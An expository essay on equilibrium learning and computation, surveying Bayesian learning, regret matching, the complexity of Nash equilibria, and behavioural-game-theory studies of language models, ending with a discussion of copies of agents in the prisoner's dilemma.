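A grain of truth is hard to secure because the opponent's true strategy includes the opponent's own beliefs, updates and best responses, and a player's initial beliefs have to cover strategies of that kind. Agents embedded in the environment they are trying to model face the same problem.

The earlier coin-matching game, without its third player, shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose both players follow definite rules, care only about the current round, and have learned to predict each other's next choice. The player who wants a match copies the choice they predict, while the player who wants a mismatch chooses the opposite of what they predict. They cannot both succeed, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

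John Nachbar generalised this conflict in 1997, showing that in many repeated games, if players can learn to predict every strategy in a wide and varied class, their best responses will fall outside that class. A player who can learn to predict simple strategies responds with a more complicated one, which an opponent with the same ability cannot learn to predict.

Two players who both toss coins can forecast each other's odds perfectly, but a player who best responds has no reason to toss a coin unless both choices are exactly equally good. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) removed such ties by changing the payoffs of a simple game by small random amounts, with each player knowing only the changes to their own payoffs. They proved that the players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come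 close to a Nash equilibrium.

Thomas Norman (2022) recovered part of the positive result. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, explains that Norman required players to predict and respond well only along the actual path of play, not after every history that might have occurred. This weaker requirement removes Nachbar's contradiction except in a class Norman calls MM\* games.

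A two-player game belongs to this class, MM\*, if both players can guarantee more by randomising than they can get by committing to a single action that the opponent sees and best responds to. Rock-paper-scissors is MM\*, because a player who commits to rock will lose, but one who randomises evenly breaks even. So is the zero-sum game with Top and Bottom, where the row player gets −1 by announcing Top and can guarantee 1/7 by mixing. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because a player who announces defection gets 1, which is also the most that player can guarantee.

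### Language models as learners

Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose an exact best response, which poorly describes a language model that samples its answers. Kang instead assumes posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and plays a best response to that hypothesis.

This reduces the agent's expected payoff only slightly once it has learned enough. Kang proves that when payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss, compared with responding to the full set of beliefs, is at most the probability that two independent draws would pick different hypotheses. For an agent that thinks one hypothesis 90 per cent likely and another 10 per cent likely, that probability is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99 per cent and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02.

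Kang's theorem needs several further assumptions. The game must not be MM\*, a condition that rules out rock-paper-scissors. Each agent must be choosing among a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one, and experience must eventually rule out every strategy on the list that would call for a different response than the true one does. The agents must also carry out the plans they select. Under these assumptions, their play comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game and stays close. Kang cites evidence that language models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but that evidence comes from stable environments, and an opponent that is also learning keeps changing its choices. Kang replies that a learning opponent still follows one fixed plan for reacting to events. However, the theorem applies only if that plan is on the agent's list.

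A second result covers agents that look only one step ahead. In a prompting method from Akata and colleagues (2025), the model predicts the opponent's next move and then chooses its own. Kang proves that if every agent does this by a deterministic rule and learns to predict the path of play, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, because only the prospect of later rounds gives an agent a reason to cooperate.

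Kang tested these predictions on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two copies play each other in five games:

- Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which
- a prisoner's dilemma
- a game in which two firms decide when to run price promotions
- a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk
- a game between a seller who chooses a product's quality and a buyer who decides whether to buy

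Kang ran each game 20 times for at least 200 rounds, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after that. The model answered directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move before answering, or used posterior sampling.

Kang first counted how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched either a single-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Every method scored 100 per cent in every game, except for direct answers, which scored 0 in the game between seller and buyer. The test is lenient, because in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection pass, and a pair fails only when one player cooperates and the other defects.

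For a stricter test, Kang described one cooperative strategy in the prompt and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the strategy was to cooperate, punish a defection for three rounds, and then forgive. Agents using posterior sampling kept to the cooperative path in at least 99.5 per cent of rounds in all five games, while the other two methods scored 0 per cent in every game. Kang then withheld the payoffs, so each agent had to infer its own from noisy observations. The table shows the percentage of rounds on the cooperative path in that version.

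| Game | Direct answer | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotions | 0.0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Seller and buyer | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

The gap between the last two columns is what the theory predicts for agents that plan ahead and agents that do not. But the model only picked the opponent's likely strategy from a short list that Kang supplied. A program then simulated the candidate replies and selected the one with the highest payoff. The prompt had also settled in advance which equilibrium to select. The experiment shows that a model with this support can carry out an equilibrium that someone else has chosen, but not that two models would reach one on their own.

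### Learning without beliefs

The games that defeat Bayesian learners include many zero-sum games, and a different kind of learning works well there. It requires no beliefs about the opponent at all. The player only keeps track of regret, which is how much more they would have earned by playing some fixed action in every round so far, against the same choices by the opponent. If aₜ and bₜ are the two players' choices in round t and u is the player's payoff, the regret for action a is

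R(a) = sum over all rounds t of [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Regret matching is a simple rule for keeping this number low. The player chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, the player can choose any action. The following table shows the rule for the row player in the game with Top and Bottom. The row player gets 3 from Top if the column player chooses Left and −1 if the column player chooses Right, and gets −2 from Bottom against Left and 1 against Right.

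| Round | Choices | Payoff | Payoff from the other action | Regret for Top | Regret for Bottom | Chance of Top next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, Right | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Bottom, Left | −2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5/7 |
| 3 | Top, Right | −1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5/9 |

The rule works because gains and losses in regret offset each other. Before round 3, the regrets are 5 for Top and 2 for Bottom. If the column player chooses Right, the row player has a 5/7 chance of playing Top, which adds 2 to the regret for Bottom, and a 2/7 chance of playing Bottom, which takes 2 off the regret for Top. The expected changes are therefore +10/7 for Bottom and −4/7 for Top. They cancel when weighted by the current regrets, since 2 × 10/7 − 5 × 4/7 = 0. They also cancel if the column player chooses Left. The sum of the squared regrets therefore grows by no more than a fixed amount per round on average,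 and the regrets grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This means that regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, although reducing the bound on it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies have low exploitability. Let v be the row player's average payoff. The row player's regret per round is the most they could have earned against the column player's average strategy, minus v. The column player's regret per round is v minus the least that the row player's average strategy could have earned against any column strategy. When the two regrets are added, v cancels, and the sum is the exploitability of the pair of average strategies. If both players have a regret of 0.01 per round, their average strategies have an exploitability of 0.02. The strategies they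 use in individual rounds may still cycle without converging, so play in a single round can be far from equilibrium.

In other games, players can have no regret even though their average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the averages leave out how the players' choices line up from round to round. Suppose the players in the coordination game both choose A in odd rounds and both choose B in even rounds. Each earns 1.5 on average and would have earned only 1 by always choosing A, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is an even mix of A and B, and if both mixed independently in that way, either would do better by always choosing A.

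In every game, low regret guarantees that the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over actions, which can be thought of as advice from a mediator. No player would gain by deciding, before hearing the advice, to play one fixed action instead. In Aumann's correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by disobeying even after hearing it. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria under a finer version of regret matching, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another only in the rounds where they played the first.

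### Poker and Stratego

Poker has too many situations for a player to compare complete strategies one by one. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta found that a program could track regret separately at each decision point, weighted by the chance that the cards and the other players' choices lead there. If regret is low at every decision point, it is low for the whole game. The limit hold'em program that Parkes admired used a version of this method.

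Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University extended this work to no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount. Their program Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game through self-play and refined it during each hand. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game. Their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. No theorem guarantees that self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium with six players, or that an equilibrium strategy would protect one player against the other five. Pluribus's success is therefore evidence that it played well, but not that it reached an equilibrium.

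In 2022 DeepMind applied a related idea to Stratego, a two-player board game with hidden pieces and far more possible positions than poker. Its program, DeepNash, trained a neural network through self-play, with payoffs adjusted to discourage the network from moving far from a reference strategy. This damps the circling, so the current strategy settles down as well as the average. DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform.

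### Rules that cannot reach equilibrium

Regret matching uses only a player's own payoffs and the record of play. Hart and Mas-Colell call such rules uncoupled because they do not use the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they studied rules under which players continuously adjust their mixed strategies in response to the current ones. They proved that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Whether a combination of strategies is an equilibrium depends on every player's payoffs, but under these rules each player can take only their own payoffs into account.

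Kalai and Lehrer's players also know only their own payoffs, but the grain of truth assumption gives them some advance information about their opponents. Random experimentation is another way around the result. Later work found uncoupled rules under which dissatisfied players try strategies at random until everyone is content, and play is near equilibrium most of the time. But these rules are close to blind search and can take extremely long to reach equilibrium when there are many players.

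Milionis and colleagues (2023), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, let players use one another's payoffs as well. They considered every rule that smoothly and deterministically turns the players' current mixed strategies into their next ones, and proved that for some games no such rule leads to Nash equilibrium from all starting points. The games in that proof are unusual because tiny changes to the payoffs would alter the set of equilibria. But their second result, which extends the impossibility to approximate equilibria with a small enough margin of error, covers a range of games and still holds after such changes. For those games, knowing the players' learning rule may not be enough to predict that they end up near an equilibrium.

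### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Even where a learning process reaches equilibrium, it may take too long to matter. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium can be computed quickly. The row player in the game with Top and Bottom chooses p between 0 and 1 to make v as large as possible, subject to 5p − 2 ≥ v and 1 − 2p ≥ v. This is a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve linear programs in time that grows only as a power of their size (polynomial time).

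No one knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium in games in general. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) showed that the problem is complete for a class called PPAD, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also be a fast method for every other problem in the class. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but that approach does not fit problems that always have a solution, and Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

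The problem that defines PPAD is End of a Line. It concerns a set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One circuit computes the point after any given point, and another computes the point before it. Given a point where a line begins, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist because a line through finitely many points has to stop somewhere, but the number of points can be exponential in the size of the circuits. Researchers believe PPAD problems are hard because decades of work have not produced a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem.

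Daskalakis and his co-authors concluded from this that there are probably games in which learning agents take prohibitively long to reach equilibrium. If some rule with easily computed steps took the players of every game to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, a computer could simulate the players and solve every problem in PPAD. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result to approximations whose error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. Their result holds even for two players.

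Players might settle for an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with n actions per player has such an equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a list of about (log n)/ε² actions, possibly with repeats. For a fixed ε, a computer can try all the lists in roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The best guarantee from polynomial-time methods is far weaker. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered the guaranteed ε from 1/3 to about 0.31, which still allows a player to gain almost a third of the payoff range by changing strategy.

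Two lower bounds suggested that a running time of n^(log n) is close to the best possible, but each rested on an unproved assumption. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2015) showed that a substantially faster method for finding an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved a similar bound for finding any approximate equilibrium, provided ε is small enough, but relied on a separate Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD.

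### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The original exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some constant c above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is smaller than n by a factor of about √(log n)/log log n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

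Linear programming and the PPAD-completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis. In November 2026, *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* used the two-player completeness theorem to show that finding a more restricted kind of equilibrium is also PPAD-complete.

The lower bound proved by Braverman and his co-authors has lost its support. Their argument turns a formula with n variables into a game with roughly N = 2^√n actions, for which N^(log N) is about 2^n. A much faster way to find good equilibria would therefore yield a much faster way to solve 3-SAT, but that would no longer be a contradiction. The bound may still be true, because the argument only turns formulas into games, so the new 3-SAT algorithm does not by itself find equilibria any faster. A slightly weaker assumption, that 3-SAT requires an exponent larger than n^0.99, or than any other power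 of n below the first, is compatible with the new algorithm and would imply nearly the same bound. Earlier work had also linked finding good equilibria to finding a small hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, and that link never involved the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The refutation bears on Rubinstein's assumption but does not disprove it. Finding another end of a line reduces to solving a 3-SAT formula about as large as the circuits, so a faster method for 3-SAT is also a faster method for End of a Line. However, Rubinstein assumed only that End of a Line takes about 2^n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than one such factor. Rubinstein also proved a bound that needs no assumption about running times. In a game with n players, an algorithm that can learn the payoffs only by querying one combination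 of actions at a time needs exponentially many queries to find an approximate equilibrium. This bound applies to agents that must discover their payoffs by playing.

For now, the claimed refutation has no practical effect on computing equilibria. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. A month before the claimed refutation, Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, combined the PPAD version of ETH with a conjecture that PPAD problems stay hard even when a solution may violate a small share of the constraints. Together, the two assumptions imply that the Lipton, Markakis and Mehta method is close to optimal for almost any margin of error, including margins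 that shrink as the game grows.

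## The view that limited and noisy reasoning predicts better than Nash equilibrium

Behavioural game theory keeps the idea that players respond to one another but drops the assumption that they do so perfectly. In experiments, people depart from Nash equilibrium in regular ways, so a theory of how their reasoning is limited can predict what they will do. Wright and Leyton-Brown reported in 2017 that such theories can predict people's choices in one-round games better than equilibrium does.

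This approach might extend to language models because they learn from text written by people and may have picked up the same habits of reasoning. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, argue that perfect rationality is an especially poor assumption for systems that learn from human data and choose their outputs partly at random.

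### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best-known test of limited reasoning, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The game is often called a beauty contest, after a passage from John Maynard Keynes (1936) that *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes. Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who win by picking the faces that the other entrants will pick.

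The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67, and a guess above 67 is never better than 67. If everyone avoids such guesses, the target cannot exceed 44, then 30, and so on towards 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. (If players must choose whole numbers, everyone guessing 1 is also an equilibrium.)

People rarely guess 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment guessed 36.73 on average. None chose 0, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. When they played again after seeing the results, their guesses moved towards 0.

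Level-k reasoning explains the first-round guesses by assuming that players stop after a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player does not think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, ignoring the small effect of their own guess on the average. Nagel's average would fit a mixture of players at the lowest levels.

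It is odd for a level-3 player to believe that everyone else is at exactly level 2. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, instead has each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!

If τ is 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore thinks that 40 per cent of the others will guess 50 on average and 60 per cent will guess 33, so it expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27. By the same reasoning, a level-3 player guesses 24 instead of 15, because some of the others may not be thinking at all.

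### Choosing with errors

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows for mistakes instead of shallow thinking. Players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect the same of others. In the usual logit form, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected payoff from a, given how often the other players choose each of their actions. The precision parameter λ measures how sharply a player responds to differences in payoff. When λ is 0, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. It is an equilibrium concept because the probabilities that players expect of one another must be the ones the formula produces.

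Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that each player cooperates with probability c. Defecting earns 1 + 4c on average and cooperating earns 3c, a difference of 1 + c, so

c = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 + c))).

The solution is c = 0.34 if λ is 0.5 and c = 0.10 if λ is 2, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation. The formula can therefore account for some of the cooperation in experiments, but only as error, and it never predicts a cooperation rate above one half.

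### Why a guess can be too low

*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, February 2026) reported that language models guess lower than people do. The research was by Alekseenko and colleagues, who adapted 16 earlier experiments with people into prompts and collected 50 answers per experiment from each of five models. The table shows the average guesses in their versions of Nagel's two games.

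| | Two-thirds of the average | Half of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.73 | 27.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 19.58 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 20.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 12.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 9.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 2.00 |

A low guess is closer to equilibrium, but the prize goes to whoever is closest to the target. Two-thirds of the students' average is about 24.5, so a player who guessed 0 would miss by 24.5, while a level-1 player who guessed 33 would miss by only 8.5. Guessing 0 is a best response only if the others also guess 0 or close to it.

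HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes from this research that models often play "too smart" and lose. The figures support this for Llama, which missed the two-thirds target by almost 22 on average, but the two GPT models missed it by less than 3. In the other game, the target was about 13.5, so Claude was very close and both GPT models guessed too high. None of the models played against people, and an average guess cannot show how often a model would have come closest. The prompt also described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have been imitating such a player as well as trying to win.

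All five models adjusted to their opponents, guessing lower against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection than against people with low scores. But they missed that the lower number always wins in the two-player game. If the guesses are 10 and 40, for example, the target is 16.7, which is much closer to 10. Guessing 0 therefore cannot lose. Against first-year economics students, GPT-4o guessed about 26 on average, whether it had one opponent or seventeen. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the 500 explanations for the two-player games, and it found none that gave the reason why 0 is safe. People tend to miss this too. In an earlier experiment, only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

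People may also play differently against machines. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) found that people overestimate rivals who have AI guidance and reason at higher levels against them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a similar expectation when the opponent is a language model. If people lower their guesses for this reason, the target falls too, and a model that relied on Nagel's results would guess too high.

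### Estimating depth in 22 models

Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 one-round games, with 30 runs of each, including zero-sum games, prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems and games with private information. They estimated each model's depth of reasoning with truncated quantal response equilibrium, which combines the two theories above. As in the cognitive hierarchy model, levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and each player responds to the lower levels. Players also make errors, but a level-k player chooses with precision γ × k, so deeper reasoners make fewer. The parameter γ is meant to account for the effect of the particular game. For each game, the researchers chose the values of τ and γ that made the observed choices most probable, and they reported τ as the model's reasoning depth.

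OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest or joint-highest τ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and OpenAI's o1 in four. But the estimates for a single model vary greatly between games, as these examples from the basic version of each game show.

| | Zero-sum | Cooperation | Prisoner's dilemma type | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 |
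| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 |

Granite, a small IBM model, scored highest in the third game. If τ measured a general ability to reason about others, it is hard to see why o1 would have so much of it in a zero-sum game and almost none in a prisoner's dilemma.

Part of the problem may be that a simple game provides too little information to estimate two parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, 30 runs measure only how often the model cooperated. If τ is 1 and γ is very large, the level-0 players choose either action with equal probability and everyone else defects, so the predicted rate of cooperation is 18.4 per cent. If τ is 3 and γ is 0.45, the players think more deeply but make more errors, and the predicted rate is the same, so a model that cooperated at that rate could have either depth of reasoning.

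Jia and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). This raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic zero-sum game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. It tended to help models with low scores and had no consistent effect on the others. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), the NeurIPS version of the paper, also reports that longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

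Some estimates of τ changed when the prompt gave the model a demographic identity. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored higher with female identities, while Gemini 2.0 scored lower with minority sexual orientations. The payoffs were the same, so a model's τ depends partly on the identity in its prompt.

The models were compared with people on only one game, which earlier researchers had used with human participants. In that game, 17 of the models scored above the participants, counting versions with step-by-step prompts as separate models.

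### Games that tell the levels apart

A player's depth of reasoning can be impossible to measure even when the player makes no errors. Suppose two players each demand a share of ten coins and get nothing if the demands add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player demands seven, a level-1 player demands three, and a level-2 player demands seven again. An observer who sees a demand for seven cannot tell whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

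Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, use an example of this kind to show why some earlier tests could not measure depth of reasoning. They designed four games in which each level, up to at least the ninth, leads to a different choice. In one, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

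A model could solve that game by spotting that the numbers fall by two each time. The researchers therefore added a game for five players in a ring, where the correct choices run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. They also changed the payoffs of familiar games so that models could not rely on published solutions.

When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro made the correct choice in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, but it was within one level of the correct answer at least 91 per cent of the time. Its individual best responses were mostly right, and it usually failed because it stopped one step too soon.

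The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past choices. Even when those choices had few errors, accuracy was 81 to 91 per cent in the request game, but 10 to 18 per cent in an auction where losers also pay and below 3 per cent in a bargaining game. The models can carry out ten steps of reasoning when the prompt specifies the number. In an ordinary game they would have to decide how many steps to take, and these results suggest that they are weakest at this.

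### Adding the steps from outside

A program can also supply the steps. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, had Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, refine its choices through simulated rounds of play. They first asked the model for a choice many times to obtain a level-0 mixed strategy. They then told the model what the opponent was likely to do, asked for responses and built the next strategy from them. The three versions of the method differed in which opponent the model had to answer:

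- the strategy from the previous round only, as in level-k reasoning
- an even mixture of the strategies from all earlier rounds
- a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only the strategies found so far

In the prisoner's dilemma, all three versions reached a stable answer with zero exploitability by the second round. The results were more revealing in Colonel Blotto, a zero-sum game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields receives a payoff of 1 from the other. Without help, the model favoured weak plans, including some that left two battlefields empty and so could not win.

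When each new strategy responded only to the previous round, the strategies repeated every three rounds. Each one beat the strategy before it but could lose to an older one. The final exploitability was 1, so an opponent who knew the strategy could always win. Responding to all earlier rounds reduced exploitability to 0.22, and the equilibrium version reached 0.27. In the guessing game, each extra step of reasoning brings a player closer to equilibrium, but in Blotto extra steps can lead back to earlier strategies, and a player does better by preparing for several kinds of opponent.

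### A rival theory with no strategy in it

A low error rate in fitting past choices is weak evidence for a theory with adjustable parameters. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, compared quantal response with a much simpler alternative, using records of 1,855 games among seven models. Their paper corrects an earlier version, from which they withdrew several findings:

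- They had reported that models' bluffing converged to within 4 per cent of an equilibrium rate of 0.34, but that rate came from payoffs that the actual game did not use.
- They had described Kimi K2 as a model that defected strategically. In fact, 78 per cent of its answers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were empty because it had used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection.
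- They had reported a correlation of −0.95 between models' skill at bluffing and their skill at judging a partner's beliefs. Too few valid results remain to estimate it.
- They had sorted the models into three groups, one close to Nash equilibrium, one that fitted quantal response and one close to random, and had compared the models' λ with human values.
- They had reported that rewording the prompt stopped models from bluffing. The corrected figures show no change for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a rise from 8 per cent to about 66 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

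In the bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, but if an opponent challenges a bluff, the opponent gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2, and the honest player gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed for the corrected version, players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3 or higher. Claude Haiku instead bluffed more often as its number rose from 1 to 3, with half of its 1s, 82 per cent of its 2s and 88 per cent of its 3s.

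The simple alternative assumes that each model bluffs at some fixed rate when its number is 3 or lower, whatever the payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated that rate from 70 per cent of the games and tested it on the rest. The rates ranged from 11 to 73 per cent across the five models with usable answers, and for all five, the fixed rate predicted the choices in the remaining games better than quantal response did. For GPT-4o mini, the fixed rate gave the actual choices a typical probability of about 70 per cent, while quantal response gave them 50 per cent, no better than chance.

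These results do not clearly refute quantal response, because the fitted formula still used payoffs from the earlier version and a fixed rule for guessing how often the opponent would challenge. They do show how misleading λ can be. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the six models with usable answers cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time, yet their estimated λ was 0, the value for random choice. The formula cannot assign a higher probability to an action with a lower calculated payoff, so 0 was the best fit available.

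The size of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff halves it. Language models pick each word using a formula of the same form, with a setting called temperature that controls how random the choice is. An estimate of λ for a language model therefore reflects the experimenter's settings as well as any response to the payoffs.

### What a good fit can establish

Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can match whatever players do, and so predicts nothing, unless the errors are restricted. The logit formula is one such restriction, and its predictions can be wrong, as they are when players mostly cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Level-k needs a similar restriction on what level-0 players do. If the analyst can choose level-0 behavior after seeing the results, almost any guess can count as one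 or two steps of reasoning.

A successful prediction, like a low exploitability score, does not show how a model reached its choice. A guess of 22 may come from two steps of reasoning or from published results of the game. Supporters of behavioural game theory can reply that they only claim players behave as if they reasoned in steps, and that a theory can predict well without describing the process. Evidence about the process has to come from other sources, such as probes of a model's internal beliefs.

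Under this reply, theories are judged by how well they predict, so a theory of reasoning depth should be able to predict a model's choices in a new game from its depth in an old one. The depth estimates from Jia and colleagues varied so much from game to game that they give little reason to expect such predictions to succeed.

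## The view that agents which can be copied or read need new equilibrium concepts

Theories of limited reasoning change how well players respond to one another, but they keep Nash's assumption that players choose independently. To check whether a combination of strategies is an equilibrium, a theorist changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed. That is reasonable for two strangers but harder to justify for two instances of the same language model, since the reasoning that leads one to change its choice will probably lead the other to change too. It also fails for programs that read each other's code before they act, because rewriting one program can change what the other does.

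Artificial agents could often be copied or read, whereas people rarely are. A developer can run thousands of instances of one model, and anyone who has a program's code can inspect it. Some researchers have therefore proposed equilibrium concepts that account for these possibilities.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose two exact copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other runs the same decision procedure on the same information, so they will make the same choice. Both would rather get 3 than 1.

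Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The copies cannot communicate, so neither one's choice affects the other's. Defection is the best response to either choice, as it is against any other opponent. A friend who could see the other copy's choice would recommend defecting whatever that choice was. Each copy already knows it would get this advice, so acting against it would be strange. The philosopher David Lewis defended defection in 1979 because neither prisoner's choice influences the other's.

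On this view, an agent that cooperates confuses evidence with causes. If a gene caused both a love of coffee and heart disease, and coffee itself were harmless, coffee drinkers would die younger, but giving up coffee would not help them. Likewise, an agent's cooperation is evidence that the other copy will cooperate, but does not cause it to. Causal theorists admit that pairs of cooperators earn more than pairs of defectors, but reply that each cooperator was lucky to face a cooperative opponent and would have earned 5 by defecting.

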